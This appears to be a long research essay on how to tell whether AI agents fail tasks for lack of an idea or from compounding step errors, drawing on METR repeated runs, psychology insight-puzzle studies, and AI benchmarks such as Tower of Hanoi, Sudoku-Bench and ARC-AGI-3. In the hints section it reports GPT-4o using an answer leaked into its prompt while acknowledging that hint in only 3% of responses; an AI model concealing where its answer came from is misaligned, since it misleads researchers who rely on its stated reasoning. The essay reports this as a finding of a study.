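Developers often report success within k attempts, meaning the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. (This k is not the number of stages.) For a single task, Lorge and Solomon's formula applies, with k attempts in place of n people.

The formula is wrong if p, the chance of success in one run, is an average over tasks. Imagine two agents that each succeed in half of their runs on the same ten tasks. One has a 50% chance on every task, while the other always solves the same five and never solves the rest. The formula gives a 99.6% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which is right for the first agent. The second agent still solves only 50% of the tasks however often it tries. But it is more dependable, since it succeeds in all eight runs on half of the tasks, while the first agent has only a 0.4% chance of doing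 so on any given task.

Real agents fall between the two. METR now runs each task six times, and on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, all six runs agreed about two thirds of the time. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would agree on only 3% of tasks. Unlimited retries would raise GPT-5's success rate on these tasks from about 50% to only about 67%.

The pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI system on one task were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. If the chance of success depended only on human completion time and the runs were independent, about 60% would have been unanimous. The 60% is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system, so its runs on those tasks would be expected to agree.

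Differences in failure rate between tasks explain some of the extra agreement, but apparently not all of it. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, an agent is as likely to get four runs of a one-hour task right as one run of a four-hour task, because both involve four hours of work. This holds even if some tasks have higher failure rates than others, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The length at which an agent gets all four runs right half the time should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that puts it at more than two fifths, so either the failure rate rises during a task or longer tasks are harder from the start.

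Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found no model whose failure rate clearly fell, and several leading models whose failure rate seemed to rise. The apparent rise disappeared in the newer data when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed. Even a solid result would be ambiguous, because METR records only whether a run eventually succeeded.

Zhao tested whether early steps become harder in a longer task by giving a small AI model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. Per-step reliability can therefore depend on the length of the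 whole task, even when the steps are identical and none needs an idea. Whether this happens on METR's tasks is unknown.

### All-or-nothing results without an insight

Repeated attempts at a task that needs insight can give mixed results, because the same agent may see the trick in one attempt and miss it in another. Whether the attempts all succeed or all fail is therefore not a reliable test for insight. In the earlier example of the program that prints a wrong total, the agent thought of the cause in half of its attempts.

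Routine work can just as easily give all-or-nothing results, because small differences in reliability at each step compound over a long chain. An agent might attempt two database jobs of 96 steps each, neither of which needs an idea. On the first, it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and finishes 91% of its runs. On the second, which uses a slightly less familiar database, it gets each step right 97% of the time and finishes 5%. If it ran each job six times, all six runs would have the same result 56% of the time on the first job and 72% on the second.

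Missing knowledge can also cause repeated failure. An agent that doesn't know the published attacks on MD5 will probably fail METR's task on that algorithm in every run, while one that knows them well may succeed in every run. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows for such differences in how well a given system suits a given task.

Mixed ability among people produces the same pattern. If 20% of people solve a puzzle, each person may have a 20% chance of solving it, or one person in five may always solve it while the others never do. In both cases, a group of five strangers has a 67% chance of including a solver. The difference appears only when one randomly chosen person makes five fresh attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67% in the first case but 20% in the second, because that person either always solves the puzzle or never does.

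Limits on time and computation can also make an agent consistently fail a task that it would otherwise solve slowly. METR limits how long each run can last and how much text the model can process. An agent that needs 50% more than either limit allows will fail every run, even if it has the right idea and makes no mistakes. METR checks for this before publishing, but the effect of a limit is harder to notice when an agent has adapted to it by giving up early or not checking its work.

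Recording where runs fail would help more than adding runs. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints chosen in advance. Failures on the database job should be scattered over the 96 steps, while failures on the wrong-total task should cluster before the agent finds the cause. A missing fact could stop runs at the same point as a missing idea, so a researcher would still have to supply one or the other and see whether the agent can finish.

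## Puzzle experiments on people

A researcher who wants to supply a missing idea needs tasks whose key idea is already known. Psychologists have collected such puzzles for about a century and call them insight problems. They are easy to state, and anyone could carry out the solution, but few people find it. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba argued that nobody had shown that insight is a distinct process. Several of the experiments below were attempts to show that it is.

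### Feeling close to an answer

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, looked for signs of insight in how close solvers felt to the answer as they worked. Someone doing algebra can tell that each step brings them closer. If an insight comes suddenly, the solver should feel no closer to the answer a few seconds before it than they did earlier.

In their main experiment, psychology students tried exercises from a school algebra book and classic insight problems. One was the rope puzzle, which Davis's solving times suggested had close to a single stage. In another, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver must find the day they covered half of it (day 59). Every 15 seconds, the students marked a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to a solution.

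Among the 39 students with usable ratings, warmth rose gradually in the last minute before they solved an algebra problem and hardly at all before they solved an insight problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured this difference with a rank correlation, which averaged 0.35. Leaving ties aside, this means that when the same person solved an algebra problem and an insight problem, warmth rose more steeply for the algebra problem about two times in three. A smaller experiment, with 19 usable participants and multistep puzzles instead of algebra, gave a slightly weaker result.

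The students also ranked the problems beforehand by how likely they were to solve them. About 70% of the time, they ranked an algebra problem they later solved above one they later failed. For insight problems the figure was 54%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. But ranking the problems by the whole group's success rate ordered such pairs correctly 88% of the time for insight problems and 80% for algebra. Insight problems therefore have a fairly stable difficulty, but it has to be estimated from other people's results because solvers can't judge it by intuition. The students were also too optimistic, especially about the insight problems. They expected to solve 59% of them and solved 34%.

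Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that their criterion for choosing insight problems "was not well defined," and they proposed counting a problem as an insight problem for a particular person if that person's warmth ratings stayed flat and then jumped. Later evidence makes this definition doubtful. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done and said whether each solution had come by insight. Their warmth ratings were no different for the two kinds of solution. Ratings can also stay flat and then jump when no insight is needed, as when someone tries forty similar keys in a lock and feels no closer to opening it until one turns.

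### Puzzles that take one move

Matchstick arithmetic separates ideas from steps more cleanly. The solver sees a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and has to make it true by moving one stick. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) used only puzzles with a single one-move solution. Each takes the same amount of labor, so any difference in difficulty must come from how hard it is to think of the move.

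They predicted the order of difficulty from what people know about arithmetic. Numbers in a sum often change, but plus signs rarely do, and hardly anyone writes an equation with two equals signs. People also read an X as one symbol rather than two crossed sticks. The table shows results from 78 students in Chicago, who had five minutes for each puzzle and then tried a second set of the same kinds of puzzle.

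| Puzzle | Solution | What the solver has to change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV = V − III | IV = VI − II | Numbers | 61 seconds | 45 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and the plus sign | 95 seconds | 48 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The form of the equation | 5 minutes (the limit) | 8 seconds |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | The shape of the X | 5 minutes (the limit) | 18 seconds |

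At least half the students failed each of the last two puzzles the first time, and the experimenters then told them the answer. After that one example, students had almost no difficulty with the second set, even those whose second puzzles used different numerals in a different order. They spent a median of 19 seconds on the puzzle with two equals signs and 17 seconds on the one with the X.

An experiment with 34 students in Germany showed that these were two separate obstacles. Sixteen of the students started with equations that already had two equals signs, such as VI = III = III, which becomes true when one equals sign is turned into a plus. All 16 solved this version, and 15 of them then solved the usual one. Only 61% of the students who started with the usual version solved it. Having two equals signs made little difference to the puzzle with the X, which 69% solved in that form and 61%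 in the usual form.

The drop from five minutes to eight seconds complicates the use of human completion time as a measure of difficulty. The puzzle needs one move in both cases, but the solving time depends mainly on whether the person has seen the trick.

### Nine dots and four lines

The nine-dot problem is harder. The solver has to connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines, without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Kershaw and Ohlsson report in *Training for Insight* that fewer than 5% of students solve it in a few minutes.

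One solution starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to one space past the last dot. The second line goes diagonally down and to the left through two dots, ending one space below the left column. The third goes up that column to the starting dot, and the fourth runs diagonally through the center to the bottom right. Two of the three turns are on blank paper.

The traditional explanation is that people see a square and don't think of leaving it. A hint can test this. If staying inside the square is the whole difficulty, nearly all people who are told to go outside it should succeed.

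Weisberg and Alba ran this test in 1981, and most people still failed. Lateral Action, a website about creativity, puts the success rate at 20–25%, citing a book by Weisberg. Those who succeeded took a long time and made many different drawings. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, note that the participants followed the hint and drew lines outside the square, but often still could not solve the problem. When Weisberg and Alba also gave people the first line of the solution, 62% succeeded.

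In Whitely's model, the chance of success is the chance of finding the idea times the chance of finishing once you have it. The hint sets the chance of finding the idea to 1, so the success rate with the hint estimates the chance of finishing. If 5% succeed unaided and 22% succeed with the hint, the chance of finding the idea is 0.05 / 0.22, or about 23%. Going outside the square is then about as hard as doing the rest. This assumes that people who find the idea themselves are no better at the rest than anyone else, which is probably not quite true.

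Kershaw and Ohlsson suspected that the rest of the difficulty comes from people avoiding turns where there is no dot, a narrower habit than staying inside the square. In 2001 they had some students practice such turns, then tested them on a variant of the problem. Of these students, 63% solved it, compared with 37% of those without practice. Almost all the benefit went to students who had learned from the practice. Of the 19 who got most of the exercises right, 17 solved the variant, compared with 2 of the other 11. Some of that gap may exist because the 19 were already better at dot puzzles.

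The same kind of practice helped much less on the nine-dot problem itself. Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne report in *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations* that 12 of 80 people solved it after practicing turns on blank paper, compared with 1 of 80 who had practiced turning only on dots. In another experiment, people learned to recognize or trace the outline of the solution without being told what it was for. Seven of 60 then solved the problem, compared with 1 of 60 who had learned an irrelevant shape.

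In the last experiment, Kershaw and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. They also told people that they would need to use the shape, go outside the dots and turn in empty space. Even with these hints, which nearly gave away the answer, only 12 of 30 people solved the nine-dot problem.

Several obstacles in a row would produce this pattern. Suppose there are three, and a person has a 30% chance of getting past each. The chance of solving the problem is 0.3³, or about 3%. Removing one obstacle raises it to 9%, and removing two raises it to 30%. A hint that removes one obstacle therefore seems weak, even though each obstacle stops most people. Kershaw and colleagues argue that this kept researchers arguing for decades without resolving the question. Supporters of each explanation could cite a significant improvement, while critics could reply that most people still failed.

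Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich found the same thing with another puzzle, in which the solver moves three sticks to turn five squares into four. Among 168 people, a hint about how to see the problem and a hint that narrowed the search each had little effect alone, but giving both raised the success rate significantly. An idea can even make the search larger. In the nine-dot puzzle, once people know that they may draw outside the square, they have to consider lines that end anywhere on the page.

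Remembering a puzzle's key idea is not always enough to solve it. In a 2006 study that Ormerod and colleagues describe, 40 people who said they had already solved the nine-dot problem tried it again. Sixteen failed in two 30-second attempts, even though 13 of them drew lines outside the square, which is the idea the puzzle needs.

A hint that helps only a little therefore does not show that a task is labor-bound. The nine-dot problem has only four steps, and after the hint, people mostly need to search more and have more ideas.

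### A tumor and a fortress

A hint works far better on the radiation problem, devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general attacking a fortress before trying the radiation problem. Mines on the roads would go off under a large army, so the general sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. About one person in ten finds the converging-rays solution without the story. About three in ten found it after reading the story but not being told it was relevant, and about three quarters did when the experimenters suggested using the story.

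By the same calculation as before, the chance of finding the idea unaided is 0.10 / 0.75, or 13%, and the chance of finishing once you have it is 75%. This puzzle is much closer to a pure insight-bound task than the nine-dot problem, because the solver only has to describe the plan and has few chances to make a mistake.

People in the middle condition had just read the story and knew everything they needed, but most did not connect it with the tumor. An experiment that compared only no help with full help could not distinguish people who lack the relevant knowledge from people who have it but don't think to use it.

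### Special process or ordinary search?

Psychologists still disagree about what happens when someone sees the answer. Knoblich and colleagues think that people get stuck because past experience leads them to represent the problem in a way that contains no solution. Repeated failure then loosens the assumptions behind that representation. On this view, trying more moves doesn't help until the representation changes. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks argued in 1993, partly from the warmth ratings, that some of the processes behind insight cannot be put into words.

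The other side sees ordinary search, made difficult by misleading signs of progress. In 2001 James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed that people working on the nine-dot problem accept a line if it covers enough dots:

dots needed = dots remaining / lines remaining

At the start, the four lines must cover an average of 9/4 dots each, so a line through three dots is good enough. Six dots and three lines then remain, and the next line needs to cover two. A person can draw three acceptable lines inside the square, and see no reason to try a different approach, before finding that the fourth line cannot cover both remaining dots.

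This theory predicts that the puzzle should be easier when people are allowed only three lines, each long and slightly slanted, because a person who stays inside the square runs into trouble on the second line. Ormerod and colleagues tested this on 136 adults, and 24 of 69 people solved the three-line version, compared with 9 of 67 for the four-line version. If the difficulty came from a reluctance to leave the dots or draw sharp angles, the three-line version should have been harder, since it needs both. The result does not rule out the older explanation because, as Ormerod and colleagues acknowledge, three lines may make people see three rows instead of a square.

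Ordinary search explains the matchstick results less well. Each puzzle takes one move, so a theory of trial and error has to explain why people try some moves much later than others. Öllinger and colleagues also used matchstick puzzles that take two moves, varying how well ordinary search strategies worked and how much the solver had to change the representation. The success rate depended heavily on the change in representation and hardly at all on how well the strategies worked. But such changes may not be unique to insight problems. Thevenot and Oakhill's *A generalization of the representational change theory from insight to non-insight problems* presents evidence of them in ordinary arithmetic word problems.

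If insight were a separate process, people who are good at insight problems would not always be good at other problems. In 2005 Kenneth Gilhooly and Pat Murphy gave 60 people 24 insight tasks, 10 non-insight tasks, and tests of various abilities. Scores on the insight tasks tended to cluster together, and were particularly associated with flexibility in producing ideas. That supports a partial separation, though 60 people is a small sample for sorting 34 tasks. Other evidence suggests that insight and non-insight problems draw on shared abilities. People with better spatial working memory, which helps in planning several lines ahead, are more likely to draw outside the nine dots and to solve the problem when given hints.

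The evidence favors the view that insight puzzles differ from other puzzles in where the difficulty lies, rather than in using a special mental process. An evaluator can use the distinction without settling this dispute, because an idea that took fifty drawings to find is still one that few people find. The dispute matters more for predicting how much extra attempts will help. More attempts should help steadily if people find ideas by ordinary search, but many attempts may all fail in the same way if people are stuck with the wrong representation.

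### What an evaluator can borrow

The matchstick design is the most useful for building tests because it keeps the number of steps fixed and changes only the idea needed. It also shows that a single example can remove nearly all of the difficulty, so each solver should be new to the trick. Once a test's solutions have been published, it may soon stop measuring whether solvers can find the idea themselves.

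Hint tests need more than one level of help. Results from the radiation problem suggest using at least three conditions: no help, the relevant knowledge, and that knowledge with a suggestion to use it. Results from the nine-dot problem suggest combining hints and comparing them with equally long but useless help, as Kershaw and colleagues did with the irrelevant shapes. Researchers can give AI systems hints in the same way.

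It also helps to record whether solvers used the idea, separately from whether they succeeded. In *Key Actions in Insight Problems*, Kershaw (2004) gave 120 trained people the first line of the nine-dot problem or one of three variants. 83% drew lines outside the dots, but only 47% solved their problem. Scoring only the final answers would have counted many people who had the idea as lacking it.

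These puzzles are a much poorer model of research. Metcalfe and Wiebe adopted the suggestion that small puzzles could stand in for scientific insight, but they also described a case unlike any puzzle. Mathematicians long thought that Euclid's fifth postulate might follow from his others, but nobody could derive it because it doesn't follow from them. People given a puzzle know that it has an answer, that they need no further facts, and that they can check a solution within seconds. A researcher may know none of these things, and has to judge which problems are worth months of work. Knoblich and colleagues similarly distinguish their puzzles from long creative projects, in which artists and scientists repeatedly revise their work.

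A hint test also requires someone who already knows the idea. In research, this limits the test to problems that people have solved, and an AI system may have read the solutions during training.

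## Experiments on AI systems that vary length and idea separately

If a model receives a complete plan with its task, it doesn't need to come up with any ideas. Any remaining difficulty comes from carrying out the plan, and researchers can then lengthen the task without making it harder to understand.

### Adding numbers from a list

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The dictionary and the list of words gave the model all the knowledge it needed and the plan to follow.

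With one word per turn, five of the seven models in the main experiment got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and cannot repair a mistake, the length H at which its success rate falls to s is:

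H = ln s / ln p

This is the constant-hazard model with steps in place of minutes. For a success rate of 50%, it gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score, but it makes the longest task the model can manage ten times as long, because the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short questions can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially.

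They also let the leading models of 2025 reason before answering and gave them the whole list of words at once. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and get the right total at least 80% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Those rates correspond to accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95% per step, a difference that few ordinary tests could detect.

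### Errors that cause more errors

The formula assumes a constant error rate, but in the one-word-per-turn experiment the rate rose during the run. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the rise means that the models made new mistakes more often.

Two possible causes were the growing length of the context, which is the text a model reads when it answers, and the model's own earlier mistakes in that context. To separate the two, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less susceptible to this effect.

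Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models that do not reason first, but asking them to check their work helped only partly.

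An agent's own mistakes can therefore make its failure rate rise during a task. The addition task is much simpler than real work, where an agent can often notice a mistake and undo it. But the researchers found the same effect in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

### A million moves without a mistake

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the method stays the same. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

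Their system prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the context never grows. The system collects several answers to each prompt and accepts a move once it is three votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

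If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right move is first to get k votes ahead is:

chance of choosing the right move = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues measured, a system that always takes the first answer has almost no chance of completing all million moves. If it instead samples answers at each move until one leads by two votes, its chance is 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so reliability takes little extra computation once the steps are small.

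Real errors are not fully independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The method also depends on cutting the work into small pieces and describing the current state briefly, which is easy for disks on pegs and much harder for a large program.

Voting would not help a model find a rare idea. If the model thinks of the right idea in 10% of its answers and the other 90% agree on something else, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of choosing the right idea to about 0.1%. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognize the right idea when it appears. In that case, 20 attempts would include it 88% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues also separated execution from insight by putting the strategy in every request, and they left insight to future work.

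### Puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple left models to find the strategy themselves. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models of the time on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Around that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for much more.

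The researchers then put a complete algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for a checker-swapping puzzle, which makes this a hint test. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Under the calculation used for the nine-dot problem, a hint that makes no difference means that finding the idea was not the obstacle. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result the same way, noting that the models followed a correct plan for many moves before going wrong.

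Length could not explain the results on River Crossing, another of the puzzles, which is a version of the jealous husbands puzzle with actors and their agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. But it failed to get three actors and three agents across the river, which takes 11 moves.

Lawsen (2025) objected to the design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted models as failing these impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short. Some answers to the Tower of Hanoi stopped partway, with a note that this was to keep the list from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models handled 15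 disks with very high accuracy, though the number of trials was small.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river-crossing puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They replied that output limits could not explain the other failures, because the models went wrong long before reaching those limits. With eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move came at around move 40 of 255. This answers the objection about limits well, but it strengthens the case that the problem was execution, since the models could write a program for the solution but could not reliably carry it out move by move.

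Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still failed at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time. For River Crossing, the researchers used only solvable versions, and the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with the three-pair crossing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve.

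A short puzzle can therefore be much harder for a model than a long one of the same kind. But this does not mean the short one needs a rare idea, since a solver might get through a tightly constrained crossing puzzle by trying each of the few allowed moves.

### Sudoku with a hidden way in

Some puzzles are designed to need an idea before the routine work can begin. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 puzzles, mostly Sudoku variants with extra rules, and many start with an empty or nearly empty grid. Solvers have to find a "break-in," a deduction about how the rules interact that lets them place the first digits.

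In a puzzle called *Ascension*, each circled digit must equal the sum of the digits along its arrow, and two identical digits may not be a chess knight's move apart. The solver has to notice that these rules together force five circled digits to increase from one corner of the grid toward the opposite one. The second is a sum of three digits but must leave room for three larger ones, so it can only be 6, and the next three must be 7, 8 and 9. An expert found this in about four and a half minutes and completed the puzzle in about 35. None of the models that Seely and colleagues tried made any progress.

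In May 2025 the best model, o3-mini, solved 14% of the puzzles. It solved 73% on four-by-four grids but only 3% on full nine-by-nine grids. Larger grids need both more steps and harder deductions, so these scores alone do not show which was the obstacle. A second version of the test, in which the model places a few digits at a time and stops at its first mistake, is more informative. On full-size grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits before making a mistake. Missing the break-in would cause such early failures, but so would guessing.

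In an earlier test, Sakana AI (2025), the Tokyo company behind the benchmark, gave models partly completed puzzles, and some models did reasonably well. This resembles a hint test, but filling in digits removes labor as well as the need for an idea. A cleaner test would describe the break-in and leave the grid empty.

Scores have risen since then. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported in March 2026 that GPT-5 led on the full-size puzzles with 25.7%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the figure probably understates what current models can do. The same issue reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had the top score, 23.8%, on EnigmaEval, a set of 1,184 puzzles from puzzle hunts. Epoch AI describes EnigmaEval as requiring both creative problem solving and long chains of deduction.

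### Games without instructions

Progress has been much faster on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says that people can solve all the games, although OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

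GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By late July 2026 the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In the newest result, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In a run at a different setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

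The early scores were partly the result of a memory problem, so they did not measure only the ability to work out unfamiliar rules. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it.

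| Model and games | Standard software | Reasoning kept, old material summarized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The games and the models were the same in both columns. A model that loses its reasoning may have to work out the rules again before every move. If it gets them right 90% of the time and a level takes 20 moves, its chance of getting every move right is only 12%. If it can keep its reasoning, it only has to work out the rules once, and the chance is 90%. Losing the reasoning turns a task that needs one idea into a task that needs many steps, so a low score on a test of discovery can come from compounding errors, as in the addition task.

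Under the standard software, OpenAI's models went from 0.43% to 62.7% within a few generations, so better memory does not explain all of the progress. The models also became much better at learning the games or at keeping useful notes. Astra recorded the rules in its notes using its own compact shorthand. But ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike open-ended real-world problems.

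### Giving models a hint

Hints have had a much larger effect on mathematics problems than on the Tower of Hanoi. In *HintMR* (2026), small models worked on problems with hints from a larger model. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 78.7% on the NuminaMath problem set. Gains were smaller on MATH-500, another problem set.

If the hint supplies only the missing idea, the model would have a 59% chance (46.7 / 78.7) of finding the idea unaided and a 79% chance of finishing once it had the idea. Finding the idea would then be the larger obstacle. But a hint from a stronger model may also include some of the calculation, in which case 59% is too low.

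In an extreme case, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 17.5% of problems from AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, without help and 70.8% when the prompt leaked the final answer. With the answer in the prompt, GPT-4o no longer needed to solve the problem, but the same calculation would still suggest that it usually lacked the idea. GPT-4o acknowledged the hint in only 3% of its responses, so a researcher reading its solutions would rarely have found out where the answer came from.

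Words unrelated to a problem can change a model's score on it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, by starting each answer with a short opening selected for mathematics problems. On programming problems, these openings raised the accuracy of four models by 4 to 18 points with one prompt but lowered the accuracy of some of them with another. On mathematics problems, a paragraph break followed by the word "Okay" lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 3 to 12 points, depending on the prompt. A hint that raises a base model's accuracy by ten points may therefore have supplied no idea, so hint tests on models, like those on people, need to include a hint that contains no useful idea for comparison.

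### New to people, familiar to models

A model that has read the solution to a puzzle, or to a similar one, is like the students who had already seen one example of a matchstick trick. A puzzle that stumps most people may therefore require little more than recall from the model.

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that familiarity explained why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Solutions to larger crossings are probably rarer on the web. They also noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam. The models may have seen the older problems during training.

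Changing the details of a puzzle keeps a model from recalling the answer, but it can still recall the method. This doesn't matter for the execution test by Sinha and colleagues, which provides the method in the question, so they can generate endless new tests by changing the lists of numbers. A test of ideas needs a new method as well. Seely and colleagues argue that Sudoku variants meet this requirement because even familiar rules can interact in ways no earlier puzzle has used. But they released transcripts of thousands of hours of expert solving for use in training, so later models may have learned many of the typical break-ins.

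*ARC-AGI-3* describes the same risk with the earlier ARC tests, as developers expanded their training data to target them. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second. The new games make answers harder to memorize, and ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private set. But 25 demonstration games are public, and a developer could train a model on many similar ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho had reached 100% on the public games by the end of July 2026. Tycho writes the rules of each game as a program and tests them against what it observes.

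Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) keeps even the name of its game secret. Epoch AI does not publish the prompt, example positions, or transcripts either. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but outsiders cannot check whether the puzzles need a new idea or only careful calculation.

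## Olympiad and programming contest results

Mathematics olympiads are easier to study than Epoch AI's secret game because the organizers publish the problems and scores, and coaches publish solutions. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), teams of six school students get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. A complete solution earns seven points.

The contest is a natural experiment because its rules give contestants as much time for the easy problems as for the hard ones, which a researcher would otherwise have to arrange. Every problem also has a solution that fits on a few pages. Even so, most contestants solve some of the problems and almost nobody solves others.

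### Equal time, unequal solve rates

The table below shows how 24 contestants from four of the 117 teams did at the IMO in July 2026. The teams are the fourth-placed team (IMO, *Team Score Distribution*), the UK, which tied for eighth (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026), and two teams that tied for 57th (IMO team pages). All four finished in the top half, so solve rates across the whole contest were probably lower than in the table.

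The page counts come from *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026), by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who publishes worked solutions every year. Its solution to problem 1, which 20 of the 24 contestants solved, takes one page. The last column applies the constant-hazard model to pages instead of minutes. If length were the only source of difficulty, each extra page would multiply the success rate by 20/24, or 83%.

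| Problem | Pages | Full marks, out of 24 | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Numbers on a blackboard | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2. Triangle geometry | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 3. Dividing a stick | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 4. Cutting up a paper triangle | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| 5. A pair of inequalities | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 6. A sequence of integers | 2 | 3 | 17 |

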